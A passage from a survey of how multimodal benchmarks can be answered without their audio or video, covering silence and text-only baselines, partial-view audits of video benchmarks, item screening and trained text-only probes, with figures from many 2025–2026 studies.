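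Silence is still an audio input and can change a model's answers. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) gave audio-language models written arithmetic, science and general knowledge questions that need no sound, then added five seconds of silence. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scored 79.15% on the arithmetic questions with and without the silence, but 10.2% of its answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. For Phi-4-Multimodal on science questions, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 76.3%, and 15.7% of answers changed in this way. Longer silences had larger effects. Li and colleagues did not compare silence with another harmless change, such as rewording the prompt, which might also change some answers.

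Silence, like a blank image, can be evidence for an answer, such as "no" when the question asks whether a recording contains a voice.

Two models appear in both sets of experiments on MMAU and MMAR, which allows a rough comparison. On MMAU, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 48.5% with silence and 48.7% without audio, and Qwen2-Audio scored 38.8% and 38.3%. On MMAR, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 32.4% with silence and 41.3% without audio, and Qwen2-Audio scored 33.1% and 26.0%. Differences in prompts and scoring may explain part of the gaps between the two conditions. Silence can therefore give a reasonable average for some benchmarks, but it is a poor way to decide whether a particular item needs its recording.

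The choice of scorer also matters, because the official scorers for MMAU and MMAR look for the text of the correct option in the model's answer and can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Foo and colleagues had people mark 185 answers whose format made them hard to score. A language model judge agreed with the human marks in 97.2% of cases, and string matching agreed in 26.0%. String matching is much more reliable than that overall, because the researchers chose difficult cases.

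The effect on published scores can still be large. Ma and colleagues, who used string matching, report 30.4% for Qwen2-Audio on MMAR, about one point above chance. Foo and colleagues, who used a judge when string matching failed, report 46.3%. The first score suggests that the model can barely do the task, while the second suggests that it often can, though the two groups' prompts may also have differed.

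Scoring errors can also distort the input gain, because models tend to hedge and explain more when the recording is missing. Suppose a model gets 60% of items right with audio and 40% without it, and the scorer misses 5% of the correct answers with audio and 25% without it. The measured scores are 57% and 30%, so the gain appears to be 27 points when it is 20.

### Music questions that a language model can guess

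MuChoMusic is a benchmark of 1,187 multiple-choice questions about music, which a language model wrote from human descriptions of recordings. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave the questions to 11 language models that cannot process audio. Eight scored over 50%, and the best reached 56.4%. Llama 3 8B even beat OpenMU, an audio-language model that is built on it and takes the music as input. The comparison slightly favours the language models, because Zang and colleagues told them to guess and to think step by step, while the scores for the audio-language models mostly came from earlier papers.

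The answer options make many questions easy. Each MuChoMusic question has a distractor that is true of the recording but doesn't answer the question. For "Which instrument initiates the piece?", one option is "Rueful tune", which isn't an instrument. Eliminating it raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 33%. Llama 3.1 70B eliminated it, then correctly chose "Acoustic guitar" over a synthesizer and vocals because guitars often open folk, rock and pop songs.

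Zang and colleagues kept the recordings, questions and correct answers but replaced the distractors:

1. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, reads the question, the correct answer and a description of the recording, and writes many plausible wrong answers.
2. Qwen 2.5 7B, a smaller language model, sees the correct answer with three of these distractors at a time. The researchers record how much probability it gives each option and keep the distractor it finds most likely.
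3. They repeat this until they have four strong distractors.
4. Each question then runs four times, with a different distractor left out each time.

They measure the result with a perceptual index, the share of the language model's probability that goes to wrong options:

PI = p(wrong options) / p(all options).

A model with no preference among four options has an index of 0.75. The average was 0.427 for the original options and 0.861 for the new ones. All 11 language models fell to about chance, although only one of them was used to select the distractors. The audio-language models also fell to chance or below when given random noise instead of music. With the real music, Qwen2-Audio did well and OpenMU now beat Llama 3 8B, so the new version seems to be a better test of hearing.

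However, an index above 0.75 creates a different pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B assigned the correct answer an average probability of 57% on the original questions but only 14% on the new ones, well below an equal share. A model that learned to avoid the most obvious option could therefore beat chance without listening. New distractors also can't fix a bad question. In two of the original items, the "correct" answer is "Not specified in the description", and 17 mention where the music was recorded, which nobody can reliably tell by listening.

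Newer music benchmarks still have some of these problems. *Music I Care About* (2026) reports scores above chance both with no music and with random noise.

In *Don't CLAP*, Cheng and Lerch (2026) show why comparing average scores with and without audio may not be enough. They wrote pairs of captions for 400 music recordings, swapping one property between two instruments. For example, one caption describes a distorted guitar and a clean piano, and the other a clean guitar and a distorted piano. Qwen2-Audio preferred the correct caption 64.4% of the time without the music and 68.1% with it. The two tasks differed, however, since the model compared both captions without the music but judged them one at a time with it.

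The small gain combines two different kinds of behaviour. For captions about which instrument starts first, Qwen2-Audio mostly repeated its text-only guess, scoring 92% when that guess had been right and 38% when it had been wrong. For captions about tone, such as "distorted" and "clean", it apparently used the music, though not very well. Its accuracy fell from 68.2% to 63.9% when it heard the music, but its choices had almost no relation to its earlier guesses, and it scored 62% on the pairs where the guess had been wrong.

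Cheng and Lerch then made pairs of recordings that differ only in which instrument enters first, so that each caption is right for only one of the two. Qwen2-Audio scored 53.7% (95% interval 49.7% to 57.6%). It no longer appeared able to hear the order of the instruments, although these recordings also came from a different collection and contained artificial silences.

### Medical speech and medical sounds

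Removing the audio lowers scores much more on some benchmarks. *MedMosaic* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) presents 46,701 questions about medical recordings, most with ten answer options. Without audio, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.5% to 38.1%, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from 42.8% to 30.8%, and Audio Flamingo 3 from 24.1% to 21.0%. Rajgarhia and colleagues conclude that the audio matters and that models can't easily solve the benchmark from text alone.

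That is true of the speech questions but much less so of the others.

| Questions | Items | Gemini, audio | Gemini, none | Qwen, audio | Qwen, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 11,754 | 66.6% | 30.4% | 52.7% | 11.5% |
| Speech with other sounds | 10,884 | 60.2% | 28.9% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| Coughs | 3,882 | 52.8% | 32.3% | 48.4% | 46.1% |
| Heart sounds | 9,729 | 47.2% | 51.2% | 33.8% | 42.5% |
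| Lung sounds | 585 | 51.6% | 43.9% | 36.6% | 63.3% |

Both models answered questions about heart sounds more accurately without the recordings. Across all 14,196 questions about cough, heart and lung sounds, the recordings raised Gemini's accuracy by about 3 points and lowered Qwen's by about 6. Without audio, Qwen scored 63.3% on lung sounds, far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the questions or options must contain strong clues. This is hard to see in the overall result because about 70% of the items involve speech.

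One category exaggerates the need for audio. In 1,812 items, a synthetic voice reads the question aloud at the end of the recording. Removing the recording probably removes the question as well, and the three models scored between 0% and 9.9% without the audio.

### Replacing the sound with words

A transcript or caption still gives the model some information from the recording, so a good score means that the necessary information can be put into words, not that the question can be answered without sound.

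Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2-Audio's written descriptions of the MMAR recordings to o1 and four other language models, and all five scored between 47.6% and 55.5%. Qwen2-Audio scored 30.4% when given the recordings. The descriptions evidently contained useful information, but either Qwen2-Audio couldn't use it to answer correctly or string matching failed to recognise some of its correct answers.

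Better captions preserve even more of the information needed to answer the questions. In *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 70.9% on MMAU and 71.8% on MMAR using only captions written by a Gemini model. Its accuracy on MMAR was 82.0% for speech and 49.0% for music. Captions probably preserve what people say better than how music sounds, but MMAR's music questions are also harder for models given the audio. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, scored 72.1% on speech and 51.0% on music.

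*STAR-Bench* (2025) targets details that captions leave out, such as the movement of a sound through space. Replacing the audio with captions lowered scores by 5.9% on MMAU and 9.0% on MMAR, but by 31.5% and 35.2% on STAR-Bench's own items. *STAR-Bench* argues that earlier benchmarks mostly test what text can represent. This is a fair criticism of a benchmark that claims to test fine-grained hearing, but less fair of one that tests whether a model understands a conversation.

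Wei, Ma and Chen (2026), in *AuDiR*, replaced the general caption with exactly the observation that each question needs. In one example, the model hears a car pass and must estimate its speed from the change in pitch. The written observation gives the two frequencies, and a separate text gives the formula. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored as follows on 201 four-option items:

| Input besides the question | Accuracy |
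|---|---|
| Recording | 29.3% |
| Recording and formula or rule | 31.3% |
| Recording, rule and written observation | 98.5% |
| Rule only | 23.9% |

When the model is given the rule, adding the recording raises its score by only 7.4 points, less than a third of the gain on MMAU's speech questions. Yet these items seem to require the recording. The model scored about chance without it and nearly 100% when told what it contained, but couldn't extract the measurements from the sound. A small gain from audio can therefore mean either that the text reveals the answer or that the model processes audio poorly, and the text-only score helps distinguish the two. On MMAU-Pro's questions about other sounds, the text-only score was far above chance. The checks on AuDiR's written observations are still incomplete, and earlier versions sometimes revealed the answer.

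Transcripts help separate the words in a recording from the voice. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish speech benchmark, compares models given the recording with a language model given an automatic transcript and with language models given neither. If scores are as high with the transcript as with the recording, the questions may test only the words.

*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) uses this comparison on 206 cases in which something in the voice or recording should change a decision. A language model that read only transcripts showed almost no effect of the voice (0.01, interval −0.02 to 0.05), and two other language models gave similar results. Eleven systems that heard the recordings showed a larger effect than this baseline. Adding written labels for emotions and sounds to the transcript raised the effect to 0.06, so part of what a voice conveys can be written down.

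A model may get the same score from recordings and transcripts because the benchmark doesn't require the voice or because the model doesn't use it. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) concludes that the speech models it tested had the acoustic information internally but left most of it unused. Testing people on both the recordings and the transcripts would help to separate the two explanations.

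### Benchmarks that select for audio dependence

Several 2026 benchmarks check whether each item needs its recording before including it. *Omni-DeepSearch* (2026), which tests how well models search for information about a sound, removes questions that reveal what the sound is. *LongAudioSpan* (2026) rejects questions that a model can answer from the text or the transcript, or that mention events missing from the recording. In one run, about 8% of the candidates passed the automatic checks. Questions about understanding usually failed because the transcript answered them, while reasoning questions failed most often because a model could guess the answer from general knowledge.

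*Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these selected sets, which comes from a public challenge. The organisers discarded items if more than one audio-language model answered correctly when given silence, if a model without the sound ranked the correct option as most likely, or if a language model could answer from common sense. People then checked the remaining answers and distractors. The final test has 3,000 four-option items. The best of 36 submissions scored 58.3%, and all 36 missed the same 233 items, some of which may be faulty.

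Passing these checks doesn't guarantee that a different model will need the recording. *Learning from Audio-Dependency Errors* (2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on the challenge's 1,607 development items, which had gone through the same selection, with the right recording, with empty audio and with a recording from another item. The model needed the right recording to answer 374 items (23.3%). The other 77% are not necessarily answerable from the text, because they include the items the model got wrong even with the right recording. But it answered 402 items correctly both with the right recording and with empty audio. Random guessing without the recordings would account for only about 250 such items, given that Qwen3-Omni got about 1,000 items right with the recordings in the organisers' own run.

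## Partial views: experiments on video and audio-visual benchmarks

A video gives a model many images and often a soundtrack, so it offers more ways than a single image to answer a question without the ability the question is meant to test. Suppose an item asks what a woman picks up after closing a drawer, and the options are a lamp, a bicycle, a sandwich and an umbrella. If the video shows a lamp and none of the other three, a model can answer from one frame showing the lamp or from a written list of the objects in the video. It would need the order of events if she handled all four. Evaluators look for such shortcuts by giving the model a partial view: one frame, captions in place of the frames, the frames in random order, a short excerpt, or only the sound or the picture.

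These checks are older than today's models. *Not Another Text Benchmark* (Chakraborty, Wang et al., 2026) recounts that earlier video models relied heavily on single frames, and that one well-chosen frame was enough for the question-answering tasks of the time. Other researchers shuffled the frames and found that most of the major benchmarks consisted mainly of categories recognizable from a still image. TVBench and TOMATO, two newer benchmarks of temporal order, then showed that shuffling could leave scores intact even on benchmarks presented as tests of temporal understanding.

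### Five levels of access

Song and colleagues applied the whole range of checks to 115 English multiple-choice video benchmarks, taking up to 300 questions from most of them. They call a model that receives less than the full video an attacker. A benchmark's exploitability at a given level of access is

best attacker's accuracy − chance level.

They compare this with the accuracy of a reference model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which normally sees 32 frames in order. A benchmark "breaks" at the first level where the best attacker comes within five points of the reference model's accuracy or exceeds it. For example, if the reference model scores 70% and the best text-only attacker scores 60%, the benchmark passes the text level. If an attacker with one frame then scores 66%, the benchmark breaks at the frame level.

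| Level | What the attackers receive | Benchmarks that break |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The answer options without the question | 17 |
| Text | The question and the options | 13 |
| Other items | Also questions and answers from the rest of the benchmark | 5 |
| Frame | The question and options with one frame, or with captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or frames from only a tenth of the video | 15 |
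| Hold at every level | | 38 |

Given only the options, Claude Opus 5 picked the correct one for 240 of 300 items in ExAct, a benchmark of expert commentary on physical skills. In one of those items, the correct option uses "participant" while the other four use "player", and it is the only option that doesn't include a reason for its advice. At the text level, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were each given the question as well as the options. The text-only score on VAU-Bench was 96.0%, compared with 94.4% for a model given 32 frames.

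The attackers that use other items can exploit repeated questions. In TimeScope, for example, questions about two different videos both ask what a girl does after getting a cup of coffee, and they have the same options and the same answer. An attacker that copies the answer to the most similar earlier question gets the second one right.

In the caption attack, a small model describes each of 32 frames in one sentence without seeing the question, and Claude Opus 5 answers from the descriptions. One question in NExT-QA asks why a blade stopped moving. The answer options give a baby, a flat battery, a man, a lady and a girl as the cause. The captions describe a man with a drone in a garden and mention none of the other people, so Claude could choose "the man stopped it" even though no caption describes him stopping it.

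As in other text-only runs, models may answer some questions correctly without the video because the items leaked into their training data. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), which runs six video benchmarks without their videos, reserves the word "leakage" for cases with conclusive proof. Song and colleagues looked for indirect signs and found that text-only scores tended to be further above chance on benchmarks whose wording was less surprising to a language model (a rank correlation of −0.38). The wording may be familiar because the items leaked, or because the questions are conventional and easy to guess.

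### How far a break depends on the models

The attackers are different systems from the reference model, which affects what a break means. They include Claude Opus 5, so a strong model without the video is compared with a weaker one that has it. On VideoOdyssey, a benchmark of long videos, the text-only score was 44.7%, while the reference model scored 34.8% with 32 frames, so the benchmark breaks no later than the text level. But Claude Opus 5 scored 49% with 32 frames and 61% with up to 512, so the videos contain a good deal of information that the text does not. The reference model either missed it or never received the relevant frames.

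The rule's second weakness is that attackers can break a benchmark by guessing if the reference model's accuracy is within five points of chance. On long-video benchmarks where the reference model scored this close to chance, Song and colleagues gave it 128 frames, but that didn't always help. On LongTimeScope, where chance is 17%, it scored 16% with 32 frames and 19% with 128. The benchmark counts as broken on its options alone, yet Claude Opus 5 reached 45% with up to 600 frames. Some of the 17 breaks at the first level therefore show that a benchmark was too hard for the reference model, not that its options give the answers away.

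The paper's appendix repeats the count under other settings. The last row of the table below includes only the attacks relevant to what each benchmark is meant to test. Shuffled and shortened videos count only against benchmarks of temporal abilities, and text-only readers don't count against benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge.

| Setting | Break before any visual input | Hold at every level | Break before visual input, released to 2024 | Same, released 2025–26 |
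|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main audit | 35 | 38 | 19% | 34% |
| Tolerance of 3 points | 33 | 45 | 19% | 31% |
| Tolerance of 8 points | 49 | 19 | 31% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 as reference | 31 | 48 | 19% | 29% |
| Attacks matched to the claim | 29 | 53 | 15% | 28% |

The most dependable result is that about thirty benchmarks break before any visual input under most settings. The number that hold varies much more, from 19 to 53. An individual benchmark's label also depends on the reference model. Among pairs of benchmarks that break at different levels in the main audit, 79% keep their order with Claude Opus 5 as the reference, but only 58% do with the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

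Matching the attacks to what each benchmark claims to test removes all 15 order-level breaks, because none of those benchmarks claims to test temporal abilities. A question about where the sofa stands should still be answerable after shuffling. The recount handles knowledge less well. Six reasoning benchmarks, including VAU-Bench, no longer break on text but now break on captions. The caption reader has the question, the options and its general knowledge, so it can do well even if the captions are useless. On all six, captions raised accuracy over the text-only score by at most about three points. If knowledge is a legitimate part of what these benchmarks test, their "caption" breaks are not evidence of a visual shortcut either.

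The rise from 19% to 34% suggests that newer benchmarks are easier to answer without the video. It appears under every setting, but it is based on 5 of 26 older benchmarks and 30 of 89 newer ones. Treating them as random samples gives an approximate 95% interval of −4 to 33 points for the difference, so chance could explain it. The contrast is sharper for breaks at the text level or from other items, which occur in 1 of the 26 older benchmarks and 17 of the 89 newer ones. Song and colleagues suggest that designers' growing use of language models to write questions may be responsible. The trend is not steady, though. The median text-only score was 8 points above chance for benchmarks from 2024, 21 for 2025 and 13 for 2026.

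### One frame, captions and shuffled frames

Single frames were a weaker shortcut than captions. On the 78 benchmarks where Song and colleagues could compare all the results at the frame level, one frame came within five points of the reference model on 8, and captions did so on 23. One frame beat the text-only reader by a median of 3.3 points. However, Song and colleagues always used the middle frame, which in an hour-long video will rarely show the relevant event. Earlier researchers who answered questions from one frame chose that frame, so the audit probably understates how often a single frame is enough.

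Additional frames improve scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 67% on MMWorld with one frame and 68% with 32, but its score on EgoSchema rose from 59% to 78%.

The caption result needs the same caution as the experiments that replaced sound with words. The captions follow the order of the frames, so a model reading them can work out what happened first. A break on captions shows that a strong language model can do about as well from short descriptions as the reference model does from the frames, but not that the question can be answered without information from the whole video.

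In the order tests, models received either all 32 frames in random order or frames from one continuous tenth of the video. On the 51 benchmarks that had passed the earlier levels and had results for both tests, models kept a median 96% of their own full-video accuracy with shuffled frames and 78% with a tenth of the video. These ratios include lucky guesses. If a model scores 60% on a four-option benchmark, keeping 96% means a score of 57.6%, or 93% of its accuracy above chance, and keeping 78% means a score of 46.8%, or 62%.

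The difference is largest on benchmarks that really test order. On TVBench, accuracy with shuffled frames was 48% of the full score of 63%, or about 30%, which is slightly below the chance level of 33%.

TVBench isn't typical even of benchmarks whose papers claim to test temporal reasoning. On six of these 15 benchmarks, accuracy stayed above 90% of its original level when the frames were shuffled. Seven of the 15 had shown no simpler shortcuts at the earlier levels. Shuffling cut accuracy by at least a quarter on six of those seven, so the benchmarks that needed frame order were mostly the ones without simpler shortcuts.

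A model can also score well on shuffled frames by working out their original order. If the frames show an egg, a cracked egg and an omelette, the model can put them back in order from general knowledge, so the question may still be about order despite the high score. This shortcut would fail only on videos in which events happen in an unusual order, so a test set needs some of those.

### Screening the items

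Song and colleagues then screened 381,614 multiple-choice items from 112 of the benchmarks. They ran Qwen3-VL-8B on each item with the text alone, with the options alone and with one frame. They also ran a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-2B, with 32 frames, once in order and once shuffled. Removing every item that either model answered correctly in any of these runs eliminated 76% of the distinct questions.

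The 76% of questions removed must include many sound ones that the models answered correctly by luck. Five random guesses per question would also remove 76% of a four-option test, though the match is a coincidence, since the real runs were not independent and the models often did better than guessing. One of the five runs also showed the frames in their proper order. A correct answer in that run means that the question is easy for a small model, not that it has a shortcut.

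*Kairos* (2026), another video dataset, also removed about 76% of its draft questions (19,430 of 25,707). It tested five models on each question without the video and removed the question if at least three answered correctly. Independent guessing would have removed about 10% of the questions, so most of those removed probably contained clues to their answers, although the 10% figure would be higher if the models shared guessing habits.

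Song and colleagues built Video-Index from the items that survived their screening. They took the 3,000 on which the attackers had done worst, had Claude Opus 5 check the reference answers against the frames, and kept 840, with 210 in each of four groups: perception, time, space and physics, and reasoning and knowledge. GPT-6 Astra, with tools to pick out and enlarge frames, scored 79.3% with the video and 18.7% without it. Human volunteers scored 55.0% with the video and 17.5% without it. The large gains from the video are good evidence that strong systems need it for these items.

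One item shows a butterfly's emergence from its chrysalis played backwards. All nine open models in the comparison said the insect turns into a butterfly, as did Claude Opus 5 when given a fixed set of frames. GPT-6 Astra and two Claude models that could inspect the video with tools chose the reversed version. This item distinguishes models that see the order of events from models that assume the forward order, which a shuffled-frame test would not do.

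The way Video-Index screened its items biases its comparison of models. The nine open models scored between 9.4% and 19.0%. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 1.4% without the video, because the screening had removed the items it got right, including its lucky guesses. With fixed frames, Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 9.5%. On Video-MME, an ordinary video benchmark, they scored 81% and 66% with 32 frames each. The number of frames differs between the two comparisons, but much of the wider gap on Video-Index probably comes from choosing items that small models fail.

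### What individual questions require

The audit gives each benchmark one label, though most benchmarks contain different kinds of items. In *DementiaCare-Bench*, Sheikholeslami, Qi and colleagues (2026) instead labelled each of 2,023 questions about videos that train people to care for someone with dementia. They had GPT-4o answer every question with no frames, one frame, shuffled frames and ordered frames. They ran each condition five times, with the answer options in a different order each time, and the model passed a question only if it was right all five times. Each question's label is the least visual information the model needed to pass.

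| Least information needed | Intended when writing the question | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.4% | 49.8% |
| One frame or shuffled frames | 9.9% | 15.9% |
| Frames in order | 77.7% | 34.8% |

The main reason is probably that language models wrote the questions from a written record of each clip. Sheikholeslami and colleagues point out that a question based on a text description of events can often be answered from text. A designer's label is therefore weak evidence of what a question requires, even when the question mentions "before" or "after".

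Requiring five correct answers makes a model very unlikely to pass by luck, but more likely to fail by chance. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in any run, whether or not the frames are in order. It will answer correctly in all five runs of one condition 59% of the time, so for about 24% of such questions it will pass with ordered frames and fail with shuffled ones. If it also failed with less information, the question would be mislabeled "frames in order". The true share of questions that need the order could thus be below 34.8%, at least for GPT-4o.

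*VideoKR* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used partial views to build a training set and a benchmark of expert knowledge. The team dropped a training example if two models both answered it correctly from the text and four random frames. Annotators then checked 800 of the remaining examples and flagged 52 (6.5%) as possibly answerable without the visual content. For the benchmark, several models tried questions from existing benchmarks with a single frame, and experts wrote new questions for the videos selected by this check.

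Much of the accuracy on VideoKR can be achieved with a single frame. In the audit by Song and colleagues, accuracy was 35.1% with text alone, 43.2% with one frame and 55.2% with 32 frames. Chance was 14%, so one frame was enough for 71% of the above-chance accuracy, and most of that was already available from the text. This is not entirely a flaw, because the questions are supposed to require knowledge, but the 32-frame score reflects video understanding less than it seems to.

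Adding the video can even lower a score. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) audits four benchmarks of questions about traffic accidents. Several recent open models did about as well without the video, and sometimes better. On the traffic benchmark MMAU (unrelated to the audio benchmark of the same name), accuracy was consistently higher without the video, and adding more frames lowered it further. For each benchmark, the paper reports the "blind gap", which is the text-only score minus chance, and the "visual gain", which is the input gain.

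The blind gap and the visual gain are more informative together. A large blind gap shows that the text gives answers away. A negative visual gain also requires that the video mislead the model, because a model that ignored the video would have a gain of zero. Better models can gain a lot from accident videos. On VRU-Accident, one of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues audited, one model scored 48.3% without the video and 76.0% with 32 frames. A benchmark's videos may therefore seem unnecessary when small models are tested but still help stronger models.

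### Sound, picture or both

Song and colleagues left out benchmarks that require sound. For these, the question is whether a model has to combine what it hears with what it sees, and evaluators usually run the benchmark three times: with the sound only, with the picture only and with both. *MMOU* (2026), a benchmark of long real-world videos, reports these accuracies on its multiple-choice questions:

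| Model | Both | Picture only | Sound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.2% | 36.1% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 36.3% | 36.3% | 35.6% |

The average scores don't establish that a strong result requires combining both modalities, although *MMOU* presents the gap as confirmation of this. Some questions may need only the sound and others only the picture. If the questions Gemini 2.5 Pro answers correctly from sound alone were independent of those it answers correctly from the picture alone, it would answer 61.0% from at least one of the two (1 − 0.649 × 0.601 = 0.610). A model that used whichever modality was enough, and never combined them, could therefore exceed the 57.5% that Gemini scored with both. The results show that a model needs access to both modalities to do well on the benchmark as a whole, but it is possible that no single question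 requires both.

On open-ended versions of the test, Qwen3-Omni scored 1.28 with sound alone, 1.62 with the picture alone and 2.81 with both. The model could evidently use the combination, and something about the multiple-choice format hid the benefit. Its multiple-choice result therefore doesn't show that the second modality is useless either.

*OmniReasoning* (2026) makes the comparison item by item. It gives a model credit for a question if either the sound-only or the picture-only run is correct, then compares this combined score with the score from the run that has both. For three models and two types of question, the run with both scored 9.9 to 26.7 points higher. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered 212 questions correctly only when it had both modalities, and 77 only when it had just one.

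This is much stronger evidence, because a model has two chances to guess the answer with a single modality and only one with both together. A model guessing at random among four options would be right with both together and wrong with each alone on 14% of questions, and right with at least one alone and wrong with both together on 33%. Guessing would make the second group more than twice as large as the first, but for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus it was about a third as large. Some of the 212 may still be lucky guesses, so the number is not an exact count of questions that need both modalities. Repeated runs, like those in DementiaCare-Bench, would give a more precise estimate.

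Text shortcuts can also affect the single-modality runs. *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut* points out that many audio-visual questions can be answered from their wording, and filters out such questions by permuting the answers. If a model answers a question from the text, the question will count as solved in both the sound-only and picture-only runs, although the model needed neither sound nor picture. Evaluators therefore need a fourth run, with only the text, to tell which modality a question depends on.

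Removing a modality improves scores on some tasks. *OmniAssistBench* (2026), a test of models as assistants, reports that all four models it examined did better without sound on a task that requires them to respond at the right moment. With the sound on, they tended to mistake background speech in the video for new instructions from the user. *AVI-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which the sound and the picture deliberately conflict, and most models improved when they received only the modality the question was about. Such tasks measure the ability to ignore the extra modality, so that modality is still relevant to the test even when adding it lowers scores. Averaging these items with items that need both modalities can therefore make a benchmark seem less dependent on sound than it is.

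Models with very different abilities can reach the same total score, even when there is a clear gain from having both modalities. *OmniPro* (2026) tests whether models notice events while a video is still running. With both sound and picture, video-SALMONN 2+ scored 22.1 and Qwen3-Omni scored 22.6. Adding the sound to the picture raised Qwen3-Omni's score by 2.4 points, from 20.2 to 22.6, and video-SALMONN 2+'s by 11.1. But video-SALMONN 2+ scored 17.5 with the sound alone, so having both modalities improved on its better one by only 4.6 points.

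The tasks also depend on different modalities. On event alerts, video-SALMONN 2+ scored 42.4 with sound and 3.0 with the picture. On a task that requires counting things without double-counting, Qwen3-Omni scored 30.0 with the picture and 4.1 with sound. A benchmark with more counting and fewer alerts would probably put Qwen3-Omni clearly ahead, and the opposite mix would favour video-SALMONN 2+, although both would be called tests of audio-visual understanding.

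## Training text-only models to find patterns in the test set

A text-only run uses a model without further training, so it reveals only the questions that the model can already guess. In CV-Bench's depth questions, for example, books are nearly always the nearer object. A model may have learned this pattern if it was trained on similar questions, but otherwise it may guess at chance. To find such patterns, researchers train a text-only model, called a probe, on some of the test questions and their reference answers, then test it on the rest.

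### Hypothesis-only baselines

The best-known early examples come from language inference, the task behind SNLI's sentence pairs. Each pair has a premise followed by a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the answer. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. On six of them, it scored higher than always giving the most common answer would. It scored 69.0% on SNLI, where the most common answer scores 34.3%. On another dataset it scored 86.6%, while the best published system that read both sentences scored 80.6%.

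Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got 67.0% on SNLI with a much simpler classifier and traced the clues to how people wrote the sentences. Workers who had to contradict a photo caption often used a negation such as "nobody" or wrote that someone was sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions probably made this worse by giving "There are animals outdoors" as an example of a sentence that follows from a caption about two dogs in a field, since "animal" and "outdoors" both became signs that a sentence followed from its caption.

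### The Test-Set Stress-Test

Those language datasets came with training questions. Many vision-language benchmarks have only a test set, so Brown and colleagues train the probe on the test set itself. Their Test-Set Stress-Test works as follows:

1. Divide the questions into equal parts, called folds, usually five.
2. Train a language model on the questions, options and reference answers in four of the folds, without the images or videos.
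3. Have the trained model answer the questions in the remaining fold.
4. Start again from the untrained model and leave out a different fold, until every question has an answer from a model that did not train on it.
5. Subtract the accuracy of the untrained model on the same questions.

The folds matter because a model tested on its own training questions could memorise the answers. With folds, it can improve only by learning patterns from the training questions that also help it answer the held-out ones. Brown and colleagues train only a small set of added weights, which takes about 20 minutes per benchmark on four data-centre GPUs.

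| Benchmark | Origin of the questions | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | Templates | 17.9 points |
| CV-Bench | Templates | 13.1 points |
| VideoMME | Individually written | 4.1 points |
| MMMU | Individually written | −0.7 points |

The first version of the paper reported larger gains on all four benchmarks (31.4, 33.3, 6.4 and 8.6 points), so the exact values are less reliable than the pattern. In both versions, the gains were far larger on the two benchmarks built from templates than on the other two. That makes sense, because a template is used to ask the same question about many scenes, and any skew in its answers applies to all of them.

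The probe can reveal differences between benchmarks that testing a text-only model without training misses. Before training, the model scored 24.2% on MMStar and 25.5% on the multiple-choice items of VSI-Bench, so both seemed about equally hard to guess. Training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench. MMStar's designers had removed questions that untrained language models could answer, but this doesn't remove patterns that a model could learn through training. Its questions also come from six benchmarks, so a pattern in one often won't help with another. However, part of the difference may come from the amount of training data. VSI-Bench has 2,490 multiple-choice items and MMStar has 1,500, so with five folds the probe trains on about 1,990 questions for VSI-Bench and 1,200 for MMStar.

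Besides shortcuts, part of a gain may come from the model learning to answer in the expected form instead of declining, as with Chen and colleagues' leakage measure. About half of VSI-Bench's questions ask for a number, which gives an untrained model more ways to lose points, such as using the wrong unit. It is therefore worth comparing the trained score with chance and with the score from always giving the most common answer, as well as with the untrained score.

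Information can also leak between folds when they contain questions about the same video. VSI-Bench has more than 5,000 questions about fewer than 300 videos. If only one of the videos shows a piano, a training question about that piano may help the probe answer a test question about the same room. A tested model that gets one question at a time could not benefit in this way. Putting all questions about a video in the same fold prevents this leak.

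### Knowledge and statistics

The MMMU result needs the most careful interpretation. With 900 questions, a change of three or four points could be due to chance, so a small real gain is possible. The questions also cover many university subjects, so a probe trained on about 720 of them has few examples from each. But GPT-4o scores 52.3% from the text alone, so a small gain does not mean that the questions need their images.

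Brown and colleagues explain the contrast by distinguishing shortcuts based on general knowledge from shortcuts based on statistical patterns in the benchmark. To look for the first kind, they compared versions of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, with text backbones of different sizes. On MMMU, a larger backbone raised the text-only score substantially, while adding the images helped little. On VSI-Bench, a larger backbone made almost no difference without the video, while adding the video helped a lot. VSI-Bench therefore appears vulnerable to statistical shortcuts but not to knowledge shortcuts, and MMMU shows the reverse, so a designer who checked for only one kind would miss the problem in one of the benchmarks.

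The two kinds overlap in practice. Books may be nearer than other objects in CV-Bench because people put them on tables and desks, and a model could know this from ordinary text. Brown and colleagues therefore count any pattern that makes the image unnecessary as a shortcut in a test of visual understanding, even if the pattern also holds in the real world.

### A probe that shows what it has learned

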